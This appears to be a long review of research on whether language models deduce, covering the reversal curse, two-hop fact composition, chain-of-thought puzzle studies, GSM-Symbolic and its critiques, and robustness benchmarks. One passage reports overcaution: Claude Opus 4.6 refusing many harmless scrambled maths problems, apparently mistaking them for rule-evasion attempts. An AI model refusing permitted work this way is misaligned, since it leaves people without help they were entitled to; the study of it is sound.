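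Several researchers have since reduced the problem by changing the training. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences that carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". A one-billion-parameter model then answered up to 50% of reversed questions correctly, although it had seen none of the facts in reverse. This result is hard to reconcile with the common view that the curse is a fundamental limit of left-to-right models.

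A model may get better at answering reversed questions without representing a fact and its reverse as the same fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in hidden words, including the name at the start of the sentence. On invented celebrities, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model improved from near 0% to 45.0% on reversed questions. But its internal representations of a fact and its reverse appeared no more closely related than those of two unrelated facts. The training seems to have made the model store the reverse separately. The analysis could detect only simple (linear) relations, so a subtler connection remains possible.

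### Facts stored in the wrong layers

The other case is two-hop reasoning. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on a made-up world of 2,000 entities. Unlike the random tables of Chang and colleagues, the training data stated every fact outright, the equivalent of "Ana's manager is Ruth" and "Ruth was born in Leeds". The data also contained many two-step examples built from 95% of the facts, while the other 5% appeared only on their own.

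After about 14,000 training steps, the network had fitted its training data but got at most 9.2% of new two-step questions right, even when they used facts from the 95%. Wang and colleagues kept training for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on the questions that used those facts rose to almost 100%, a late jump that researchers call grokking. But on questions that combined facts from the 5%, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps. This is a failure of deduction, because the network had learned both premises and could produce each when asked.

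Wang and colleagues traced activity through the network's eight layers and found a likely cause. The lower layers look up the first fact and find Ruth. The upper layers then look up where Ruth was born, which requires their own copy of the second fact. Training puts a copy there only if the fact was the second step in some training example. Facts that appeared only on their own in training are stored only in the lower layers, so the network can't use them after the first lookup.

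A further experiment supports this explanation. When the task was to compare two entities, for instance by age, the same kind of network did generalise to facts it had been trained on only separately. Comparison needs both facts at once, so the network can retrieve them in parallel from the same layers.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, confirmed that the second step is the obstacle. Their network gradually learned to use unpractised facts in the first step but never in the second. Sending the network's output through the same layers again, so that both steps use the same stored facts, helped considerably. Chang and colleagues had this kind of reuse in mind.

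A standard transformer can also learn to combine facts that it never saw combined in training. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, kept the architecture and changed the data. They repeated each single fact with a meaningless filler token, which moved the fact to the position that a second fact occupies in a two-step question. Accuracy on facts that had never appeared in a two-step example rose from near zero to perfect. The method worked only if the facts that did appear in two-step examples were also repeated with the filler token, and the network still needed those two-step examples. As with BERT on logic problems, the network could represent the right procedure but did not learn it from ordinary training data.

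It is less clear whether such remedies would work in a real language model. Experiments of this kind usually train a network on the answers alone, whereas a language model learns to predict every token. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) built a looped network that answered questions involving new bridge entities almost perfectly when trained only on answers. When they trained it on every token, its accuracy on those questions rose and then fell, even though it could still recall both facts.

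### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, to see whether it takes the intermediate step. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model correctly continued with "Austin". It could have done so by recalling a similar sentence, or by going from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

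The researchers built a more readable substitute for part of the network from 30 million features, many of which become active for one recognisable concept. In this substitute, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The researchers checked this by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

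That result is difficult to explain if the model had only memorised a sentence about Dallas and Austin, because changing the intermediate step changed the answer in the way the logic requires. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut operating alongside the two steps, so the answer didn't depend on reasoning alone. Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present such examples as proof that the mechanism exists, without claiming to know how common it is.

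An intermediate step does not rule out pattern matching in the strict sense either. In the two-step experiment of Chang and colleagues, fragments that led to the same intermediate token came to have similar internal activations, and altering those activations changed the answer. That network used an intermediate step even though it was swapping fragments inside coverage. The Dallas question is probably well inside coverage too, because Texan cities and state capitals come up so often in ordinary text.

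Less predictable combinations make a better test. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year given by 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium, and required an immediate answer. He chose facts with little connection to each other, so that memorised combinations would rarely help, and ensured that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions correctly. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but he could not completely rule out hidden reasoning.

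So large models can join facts that are unlikely to have appeared together, though not reliably. Which facts they can join also depends on how they learned them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with one learned in pretraining. Wang and colleagues' explanation would fit this result, because a well-known fact occurs in so many contexts during pretraining that it has probably served as a second step before, whereas an invented one has not.

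Smaller models can hardly combine two facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, pretrained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of one of the second three. With three possible answers, guessing scores 33.3%. Only the largest transformers reached about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

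## Written reasoning steps tested outside their training data

Most of the networks in the two-hop experiments had to answer immediately, but some did much better when they wrote down the intermediate step. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026, first released in 2025) examined how much written steps help a model when a problem differs from its training examples. They concluded that chain of thought is "a brittle mirage" that comes from patterns in the training data, not from logical inference.

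To control the training data completely, researchers built DataAlchemy, a program that generates puzzles about short strings of letters, and trained models only on those puzzles.

### Two operations on a word

One operation, called *shift* here, replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other, *rotate*, moves the first letter to the end, so NCCYR becomes CCYRN. A typical training example gives a string and two operations, then the string after the first operation (the written step) and after both (the answer). For APPLE with "shift, rotate", the step is NCCYR and the answer is CCYRN.

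With "rotate, shift", the step is PPLEA and the answer is again CCYRN. The order doesn't affect the answer, because shift changes every letter the same way regardless of position, and rotate changes only the positions. A model can therefore apply the operations in the wrong order, write the wrong step and still reach the right answer.

The researchers trained models on different combinations and tested them all on "shift, shift". An output counted as correct only if both the step and the answer matched exactly.

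| Trained on | Full chain correct on "shift, shift" |
|---|---|
| shift, shift | 100% |
| shift, rotate; rotate, shift; rotate, rotate | 0.01% |
| shift, rotate | 0% |
| rotate, rotate | 0% |

The model trained only on "rotate, rotate" had no examples of shift. No learner could have known what to do from that training, so its 0% is no evidence about reasoning. The training data for the model trained only on "shift, rotate" did include shift, but every example also fit the rule "shift, then rotate, whatever the instructions are", and the model seems to have learned that rule. Given HUSP with "shift, shift", it correctly wrote UHFC, then changed the remaining instruction to rotate and answered HFCU. The right answer was HUSP, since two shifts of 13 places cancel out.

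The 0.01% is much stronger evidence for the researchers' conclusion. That model had seen each operation in each position, with the result written out, and a person who had studied the same examples would probably have solved "shift, shift". Even the 0.01% may be luck, because shift and rotate give the same result for some strings. Both turn ANAN into NANA, for example. Zhao and colleagues traced occasional correct answers in a related test to this coincidence, which occurs for 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or 0.006%.

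### Scoring the steps and the answer separately

The researchers also scored the written step and the answer separately, and added a third operation, *reverse*, which writes the string backwards. The order of rotate and reverse does matter. The table gives the percentage of exact matches.

| Trained on | Tested on | Step | Answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shift, rotate; rotate, shift; rotate, rotate | shift, shift | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
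| shift, rotate | rotate, shift | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| rotate, shift | shift, rotate | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| rotate, reverse; reverse, rotate; rotate, rotate | reverse, reverse | 100 | 9.19 | 9.19 |
| rotate, reverse | reverse, rotate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model trained on "shift, rotate" and tested on "rotate, shift" kept using the order it was trained on. Every step it wrote was wrong, but its final answers were all correct because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. When the researchers repeated the test with rotate and reverse, where the order matters, the final answers were wrong too. Scoring only the final answers would have given the same behavior 100% in the first test and 0% in the second.

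These problems have only two operations, so the "step" is the result of the first and the "answer" is the result of the second. When the steps were perfect but the answers were wrong, the model had done the first operation correctly and the second incorrectly. That is a failure to follow instructions, but it doesn't show that the model reasoned correctly and then ignored its own reasoning.

Larger models provide better evidence that a model's answers may not depend on its written steps. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study by researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, which found that 30% to 60% of the steps written by leading open reasoning models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Kambhampati's lab trained a model only on correct steps and found that it still sometimes wrote invalid steps before a correct solution.

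Zhao and colleagues also gave an example from a commercial model, Google's Gemini. Asked whether the United States was founded in a leap year, it reasoned that 1776 was a leap year and then concluded that it was a normal year. The reporter for The Decoder's article *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* tried the question on GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both answered correctly.

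### New letters, lengths and formats

In one test, a model trained on strings of the letters A to M received NNNQ, which uses other letters, with the instruction "rotate, shift". It should have rotated NNNQ to NNQN, but wrote AACE, which contains only familiar letters, and then correctly shifted AACE to NNPR. Rotation works the same way for any letters, just as the argument about Dana's key works for Malk's dreek, but the model had not learned the general rule.

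String length mattered just as much. A model trained on four-letter strings got every new four-letter string right but none with two, three, five or six letters. Asked to apply "shift, rotate" to IGLLQ, it gave the four-letter answer TYYV instead of TYYDV. Padding the training strings to a fixed length didn't help, but packing examples together and cutting the text into segments did, probably because this exposed the model to more varied lengths.

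Changing the number of operations had a similar effect. A model trained on two shifts in a row was asked to shift AABD once, which should give NNOQ. It wrote an eight-letter string ending in NNOQ, then answered AABD, the result of shifting twice.

For the format test, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced between 5% and 30% of the symbols in a prompt. Accuracy fell steadily as they changed more symbols. Insertions lowered it the most, and changes to the letters or the names of the operations lowered it far more than changes elsewhere. This test is harder to interpret because some of the changes alter the problem. Deleting the name of an operation turns a two-step problem into a one-step problem, and it is unclear what a letter shift should do to a meaningless symbol.

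### The error bound

Zhao and colleagues support their conclusion with a theorem. It states that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

*R*_test ≤ *R̂*_train + 2*B*Δ + *B*√(log(1/*δ*) / 2*n*)

- *R*_test is the model's expected error on the test distribution.
- *R̂*_train is its average error on the training examples.
- *n* is the number of training examples.
- *B* is the largest error possible on one example.
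- *δ* is the accepted risk that the inequality fails because the training sample was unrepresentative.
- Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions.

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each possible example. If 70% of training problems and 50% of test problems are "shift, rotate", the rest are "rotate, shift", and the mix of strings is the same throughout, the distance is (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no example in common.

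The theorem gives an upper bound on the error. A model that made no mistakes on any test would satisfy this bound for every value of Δ, so the theorem doesn't imply that errors must increase as the distance grows.

The ceiling also stops being useful once the distance reaches one half, because the middle term alone then equals *B*, and no error can exceed *B* anyway. In the tests with new combinations, none of the test problems occurred in training, so the distance was 1 for both the combination of familiar operations and the operation the model had never seen. The theorem therefore can't rank these cases either. The researchers replace Δ with separate scores for changes of task, length and format, but their proof only works for total variation distance.

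There is a mistake in the last term too. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about how far the average of a random sample can be from the true average. It applies here only if the choice of model doesn't depend on the sample, but training fits the model to that sample. Suppose a lookup table stores 10,000 examples of one combination and gives a wrong answer for every other string. Its training error is zero, so with *B* = 1 and *δ* = 0.05, the formula limits its error on new problems from the same distribution to 1.2%. But the table covers only about 2% of four-letter strings, so its real error is about 98%.

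A correct bound needs a term for the richness of the model class, meaning the range of functions that training could have produced. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) uses Rademacher complexity for this term, which measures how well the models in a class can fit random noise.

Liang and colleagues also count errors by the step instead of by the whole problem, so an out-of-distribution problem can still consist of familiar steps. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) gives the example of 7 × 26. This problem is new to a model trained only on single-digit multiplication, multiplication by 10 and addition, but it can be written as 7 × 2 = 14, 14 × 10 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182, and every step is of a familiar kind. In their bound, the error on the whole problem is at most a constant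 times the sum of the errors on the steps, plus terms for richness and sampling. The constant depends on the length of a step but not on the number of steps. The bound is an upper limit on error, so it doesn't guarantee success, but it shows that an unfamiliar combination of steps need not be a problem if the model handles each one reliably.

### Do the results apply to larger models?

Goedecke makes three objections to the study in the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* The first is that the model was far too small to reason. The second is that the puzzles require computation instead of reasoning, because solving them never involves abandoning a wrong approach. The third is that the researchers compare models with an ideal reasoner, although people also rely on templates and do badly outside their field.

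Most of the models were small. The twelve ranged from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and eight had 60 million or fewer. But the larger ones failed in the same way. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two existing language models on the puzzles. On new combinations of familiar operations, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 8.52% and Qwen3 with 14 billion scored 0.01%. After training on problems with two operations, neither scored above 0.26% on problems with one or three.

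So size alone doesn't explain the failures. But the fine-tuning ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples, or about 3 million examples in one rigid format. The result shows what such narrow training does to a large model, but not whether the same model could follow the two operations if someone explained them in English.

Goedecke is right that the puzzles leave out the search for a solution, which is a large part of reasoning. Still, applying stated rules in order is a simple kind of deduction, and a system that can't do it has a real limitation. The lack of a human comparison weakens the case for calling the reasoning a "mirage" more than it weakens the measurements.

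The strongest evidence against a general limit is an experiment by Liang and colleagues. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, which is less than a third the size of the larger model above, on five operations: reverse, substitute, duplicate, deduplicate and rotate. The training data contained 4,000 single-step examples and 1,000 chains of three or five steps. One operation appeared only in the single-step examples. The team repeated the training with each operation left out of the chains in turn, then tested the models on new chains.

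| Operation kept out of the training chains | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 99.5% | 97.1% | 92.7% | 87.1% |
| Rotate | 96.5% | 91.9% | 86.9% | 80.1% |
| Deduplicate | 97.9% | 93.3% | 86.2% | 76.7% |
| Substitute | 96.8% | 90.7% | 84.3% | 70.7% |
| Duplicate | 93.6% | 84.8% | 76.7% | 66.7% |

If the operations in the test chains were drawn at random, 87% of the nine-step chains would include the missing operation, so models that failed whenever it appeared could not have reached these scores. Models that had to answer without writing steps scored below 10% on nine-step chains.

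The training examples are a more likely explanation than pretraining for why this worked when DataAlchemy's models failed. Pretraining can't fully account for the difference, because the fine-tuned Qwen3-14B had been pretrained too. The examples showed each operation by itself and varied the number of steps, so a fixed routine such as "shift, then rotate" would not have fitted them. Each written step also listed the current string and the operations still to do. When Liang and colleagues removed that record, average accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85.4% to 67.6%.

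Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with a near-copy of DataAlchemy. In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, they trained 45-million-parameter models from scratch on two similar operations. The models saw each operation applied twice in a row, but never one followed by the other. They scored 0% on the mixed combination, and reinforcement learning didn't help. When 2.5% of the pretraining data contained the combination, the models scored 75% before any reinforcement learning.

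Ni and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. With that penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor. If the factor is 100, a 10% chance of being right becomes 92%, but a one-in-a-million chance becomes only one in 10,000. The calculation treats each prompt separately, but in practice training on one prompt also changes how a model responds to others.

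Other experiments suggest that this spread can be large once a model has begun to combine operations. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to longer ones, but only if the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without them, the model did not improve, even though it could do each part. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports large gains on unseen combinations of 24 string operations when reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, the model solved puzzles with more numbers than those in training and puzzles whose solutions took new forms, though some lopsided forms remained difficult.

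### Quick repair by a few examples

Zhao and colleagues also tried adding examples of an unseen combination to the fine-tuning data. About one example in 6,700 was enough for the models to learn the combination quickly. For unfamiliar strings, adding examples worked when the added strings were close to the test strings, but not when they were three edits away.

The researchers see this as a patch that slightly widens the training distribution but gives the model no abstract reasoning ability. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) makes the same argument about all extra training data: "A bigger mirage is still a mirage." It cites a 2023 finding that T5, an older language model, learned to parse nested phrases only up to the depth of the examples added to its training data. Its main argument, however, concerns rules that are provably too complex for the network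 to compute at every length, and applying two operations to four letters is not such a rule. The paper also holds that no finite test could expose the mirage, which means no test result could count against the theory either.

The small number of examples is a reason to doubt the patch interpretation. In a fine-tuning set of a million items, a share of 0.00015 is 150 examples, far too few to memorise the answers for 456,976 strings. The repaired models must have been applying operations to strings they had not seen. Most of that ability was probably there before the repair, but the models tended not to use it when the instructions called for a new combination. The quick repair is evidence against the claim that the models had only memorised chains, but it supports the narrower claim that, without such examples, they fall back on the nearest chain from training.

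A better test would be to train the model on one combination it gets wrong and then try another. If examples of "shift, shift" also fixed "rotate, rotate", the model would have learned to follow the instructions rather than just that one combination. Liang and colleagues' experiment comes close to this test. They left one operation out of their 1,000 training chains, yet the models used it in new chains. This suggests that a modest number of varied examples can teach a pretrained model to combine operations in general.

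## School mathematics problems with small changes

Outsiders can't control what a commercial model trains on, but they can take a problem it solves, change a detail that shouldn't matter, and see whether its accuracy falls. The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), by a team based mostly at Apple. The team altered school mathematics problems and found that accuracy fell in most of the 25 models they tried. They suggested that the models could not reason logically and were copying steps from their training data. People still cite the study for that claim, although the models are out of date and later work offers other explanations for many of the results.

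### From a problem to a template

The original problems come from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems that need only basic arithmetic. In one, a child has 62 toys: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls. The solver must find the number of balls, which is 14.

The researchers made each template by replacing the names and numbers in a problem with variables. They gave each variable a range and added conditions to keep the problem sensible, such as requiring a whole-number answer. A program then filled in random values. The researchers made 100 templates and generated 50 versions of each, which gave 50 sets of 100 problems.

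Accuracy was usually lower on the new versions. Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, scored 87% on the 100 originals and averaged 79.1% on the new sets, with more than 12 points between its best and worst scores on those sets. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed, from 95% to 94.9%. Accuracy stayed close to the original level when the researchers changed only the names, and fell more when they changed the numbers.

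They also made problems easier or harder by removing or adding clauses. Their example is a problem about the price of a 60-minute phone call that starts at $0.60 a minute. The last three columns of the table give the percent accuracy on all problems of each type.

| Version | Further rules in the example | Answer | Phi-3.5-mini | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (one clause fewer) | none | $36 | 87.6 | 94.4 | 93.6 |
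| GSM-Symbolic | $0.50 a minute after 10 minutes | $31 | 82.1 | 94.9 | 92.7 |
| P1 (one clause more) | also $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes | $24 | 64.8 | 93.9 | 95.4 |
| P2 (two clauses more) | also 25% off bills over $10 | $18 | 44.8 | 88.0 | 94.0 |

Each added clause changes the answer, so P1 and P2 are harder problems, not just new versions of the old ones. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, lost almost half its accuracy between GSM-Symbolic and P2. Fine-tuning it on 10,000 P1 problems slightly improved its accuracy on P1 but lowered it on P2. The early reasoning model o1-preview did about equally well on all four versions.

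The largest drops came from another variant, NoOp (for "no operation"), which adds a clause that looks relevant but does not affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

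Every model did much worse on problems with an extra clause than on the originals. Phi-3-mini lost the most, more than 65 points. GPT-4o scored 63.1% and o1-preview 77.4%. When the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause, some of the weaker models improved considerably, but the stronger ones did not.

### What can cause a drop

A model can do worse after a small change to a problem for reasons other than failed deduction. Chance is one possible reason, and there are at least four others to check.

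| Cause | Why accuracy falls | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised test items | The model saw the original in training, so its first score was too high | Use problems published after the training |
| Harder calculation | The new numbers are larger | Let an ordinary program do the arithmetic |
| Distraction | The model uses a detail that has no bearing on the answer | Make sure that readers agree it has no bearing |
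| Damaged input | The change makes the text hard to read | Test whether the model can restore the original |

If a model had memorised the original problems, its score on them is little evidence of deduction, but its score on the new versions might still reflect real deduction. Arithmetic slips and misread text are not errors in deduction. Distraction by irrelevant details is more closely related to deduction, because deducing an answer includes working out which statements it depends on. Even so, reading an ambiguous sentence differently from the person who wrote it does not break any rule of logic.

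### Sampling error and larger numbers

Chance alone could explain many of the differences between GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, got 88 of the 100 original problems right but averaged 82.1% on the new ones. If its true accuracy was 82.1% on both, its score on 100 problems would have a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.821 × 0.179) ≈ 3.8

A score of 88 is only about one and a half standard deviations above 82.1, which is not unusual.

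Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, made this kind of comparison for all 25 models. The difference was not statistically significant for 21 of them. Three did significantly worse on the new problems and one did significantly better. Two of these four results look unreliable, because Mirzadeh and colleagues' table gives Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b exactly the same GSM-Symbolic scores as their fine-tuned versions. Ivanova and colleagues also compared seven models from different families as a group and found weak evidence of a real decline. The NoOp drops were significant for every model.

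They also noticed that the new problems contained larger numbers. In the toy template, the total ranges from 100 to 500 and the number of bouncy balls from 85 to 200, so the template cannot produce the original problem, which has 62 toys and 14 balls. They estimated from a separate test of addition that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic right in 82.1% of the template's problems, but in 86.6% if the numbers were closer to the originals. That gap of 4.5 points is nearly as large as the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, although the estimate covers only one template. For Llama3-8B, the gap was less than one point.

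In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that the differences are not significant under these statistical assumptions, but they rejected the assumptions. In their view, someone who understands a problem gets it right whatever the names are, and someone who doesn't gets it wrong every time, so any variation is a sign of poor understanding. They believe a person's results would vary very little on such simple problems, but they did not measure this.

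They had a better reply to the suggestion that arithmetic errors explained the fall in accuracy. They extracted the equations from the fine-tuned Gemma2-9B's answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. If a problem takes four calculations, this difference would lower the model's accuracy by about two percentage points, but it fell by eight.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, settled part of the dispute by rerunning 20 of the open models. They compared each problem with its own new versions, which the earlier reanalysis could not do because it had only overall scores. Eight models showed a significant change, but for four of them it was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the size of the numbers in the problems. A change that isn't significant may still be real, since there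 were only 100 original problems.

The eight models also seemed to fail for different reasons. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic, so it probably had trouble with larger numbers. Gemma-2b did equally well on old and new problems when the prompt made it list the given quantities before solving, which suggests it had been losing track of which number belonged to what. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the researchers found no explanation except patterns learned from the training data. The best evidence for the original claim therefore comes from two models, far fewer than 25.

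### Whether the extra clause was irrelevant

The drops in the NoOp results are too large to be chance, so the statistical objections do not affect them. But the extra clause may not have been irrelevant, since a reader might reasonably wonder why the problem mentions five small kiwis if they don't matter.

Apple never released the NoOp problems, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) made new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a clause meant to be irrelevant for each of about 1,000 problems, and GPT-5.5 then rejected those it judged a reasonable person might use in the calculation. Only 117 of the 945 usable clauses passed. These included a discount for buying at least 50 anchors, in a problem about a smaller purchase. GPT-5.5 rejected a remark that three of a player's baskets had later been reclassified as two-pointers.

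On the unfiltered problems, the drop was almost the same as in 2024. On the 117 filtered problems, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 0 to 2 points, which is within sampling error. The 2024 version of GPT-4o did as well as the newer models on the filtered problems, so the improvement must come from the choice of clauses and not from progress in AI.

This is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the original drop, but the filter may have made the test too easy. Other models will probably also ignore a clause that GPT-5.5 identifies as irrelevant. The filter also removed a remark that something had cost €12 last month, which a careful reader would not use to work out today's price. Some of the original errors came from using information about past prices in this way. In one NoOp problem, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, and the text adds that they were 10% cheaper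 last year. The problem asks what Liam should pay now, but o1-preview took 10% off, which is hard to defend as a reasonable reading.

### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Another test from 2024 avoids most of these problems. Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, and models must work out how many sisters her brother has. Assuming the siblings all have the same parents, the answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is his sister too.

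In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) gave models four versions of this problem, with no number above 7, and asked each version many times because answers vary between runs. GPT-4 was right almost every time when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. The two versions also mention brothers and sisters in a different order, but neither change affects the logic. Averaged over the versions, GPT-4o scored 59%, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models scored below 40%, and many never got it right.

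Larger numbers cannot explain these failures, and the text is short and clear. The irrelevant number of brothers may distract the models, but that is probably not the whole explanation, because they did well on every version of a control question with the same irrelevant detail. That question gave the same kind of information about Alice and asked how many girls there were in total, so the answer was again *M* + 1. The models also did well when asked how many siblings Alice has, or how many brothers her sister has. So they could do the arithmetic and count Alice as a girl, but they often failed to count her among her brother's sisters. When GPT-4 and the other better models answered correctly, their written reasoning was usually correct too. The models seem able to make this deduction, but not reliably.

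The Alice problem also shows how contamination, meaning test questions that end up in the training data, can hide such a weakness. The journal version of the study, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026), reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the problem became public, solved all four versions almost every time and did equally well when Bob replaced Alice. But it did badly on a similar, unpublished problem with both Alice and Bob.

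Nezhurina and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem to see whether contamination could produce this pattern. The model's accuracy on that problem rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions, and it also solved the version with Bob, but it still failed on the problem with both. So a model can learn to solve one kind of question from leaked examples without learning to solve a closely related one. This does not prove that the same thing happened to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one month is a short time for a new problem to get into the training data.

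For reasoning models, the researchers used later versions that were less likely to have leaked into training data. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% and o1-mini 53% on a version that replaced the brothers and sisters with male and female friends, and both still did much better with some numbers than with others. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 0.3%, although it scored 94% on MATH-500, a set of much harder competition problems. On average, the larger reasoning models clearly beat the largest conventional ones. o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% over three such problems and their scores varied little with the numbers, though contamination might have helped them.

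The study tested no models from late 2025 or 2026, and its problems are all closely related. It shows that in early 2025 a model could score well on hard problems and still be unreliable at deduction on an easy one, but not how common this was.

### Rewording and scrambling

Ordinary changes of wording have little effect on the scores of newer leading models. *TEMPER* (2026) compared mathematics problems with versions in emotional language. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and o3 scored 1 to 3 points lower on the emotional versions, which was not statistically significant on samples of 200 to 400 problems.

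Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, made much stranger changes. They took problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a competition for American school students, and rewrote them in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. Some rewrites inserted "not not" before numbers and adjectives or swapped words for their opposites. Others reversed the order of the words, mixed in a second problem letter by letter, or wrote the text up and down the columns of a grid. In nearly every case the prompt explained how to recover the original, which a patient person could do with pen and paper.

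GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer rather than because its reasoning failed. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules, but they did not test this.

Accuracy fell by an average of 53% for Nemotron-7B and 47% for Qwen3-30B, both open-weight models, and on some rewrites the open models solved no problems. These failures are better evidence of trouble reading the text than of weak deduction. The open models handled changed words fairly well but did badly when a rewrite broke words into separate letters, which makes the text look very different to a model because it divides into different tokens. On the 2024 problems, Qwen3 scored 16% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, and about 1% when it ran up and down the columns.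 Even Gemini fell from 99% to 65%. Some models also wrote long responses without finding the answer, and the researchers counted any response that reached the 32,000-token limit as wrong.

To remove the decoding step, the team gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open-weight models did worse than when given that problem alone. Damaged text or harder arithmetic can't explain this. The researchers think the model's earlier working distracts it, and they found that some of its attention stayed on the earlier problems.

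### Questions that have no answer

Reliable deduction also includes recognising when no conclusion follows. In August 2026, Golsefid tested this in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, using the same 100 problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues had used for their templates. The test covered o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Phi4-mini, none of which was among the newest models at the time.

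The two stronger models did almost as well as on the original problems when the changes left the answer the same. On a score that gives more weight to larger changes, o4-mini got 0.97 on reworded problems, compared with an accuracy of 0.98 on the originals, and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 0.92, compared with 0.94. Irrelevant sentences hardly affected either model, but they lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.89 to 0.68. All four models did worse when the prompt also contained instructions to ignore the problem or use the wrong operation.

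Golsefid then changed the problems so that they had no answer. A response counted as correct if it refused to answer or pointed out what was wrong.

| Why there was no answer | Accuracy across the four models |
|---|---|
| Essential information was missing | 92–95% |
| The problem cited made-up evidence | 78–90% |
| Nobody could know the value yet | 36–74% |
| The problem involved something made up | 33–67% |
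| A premise was impossible | 7–8% for three models, 47% for Phi4-mini |

The first row is the most relevant to deduction. If a necessary premise is missing, no answer follows, and all four models usually detected this. A system that only combined the numbers in the problem would have given an answer anyway.

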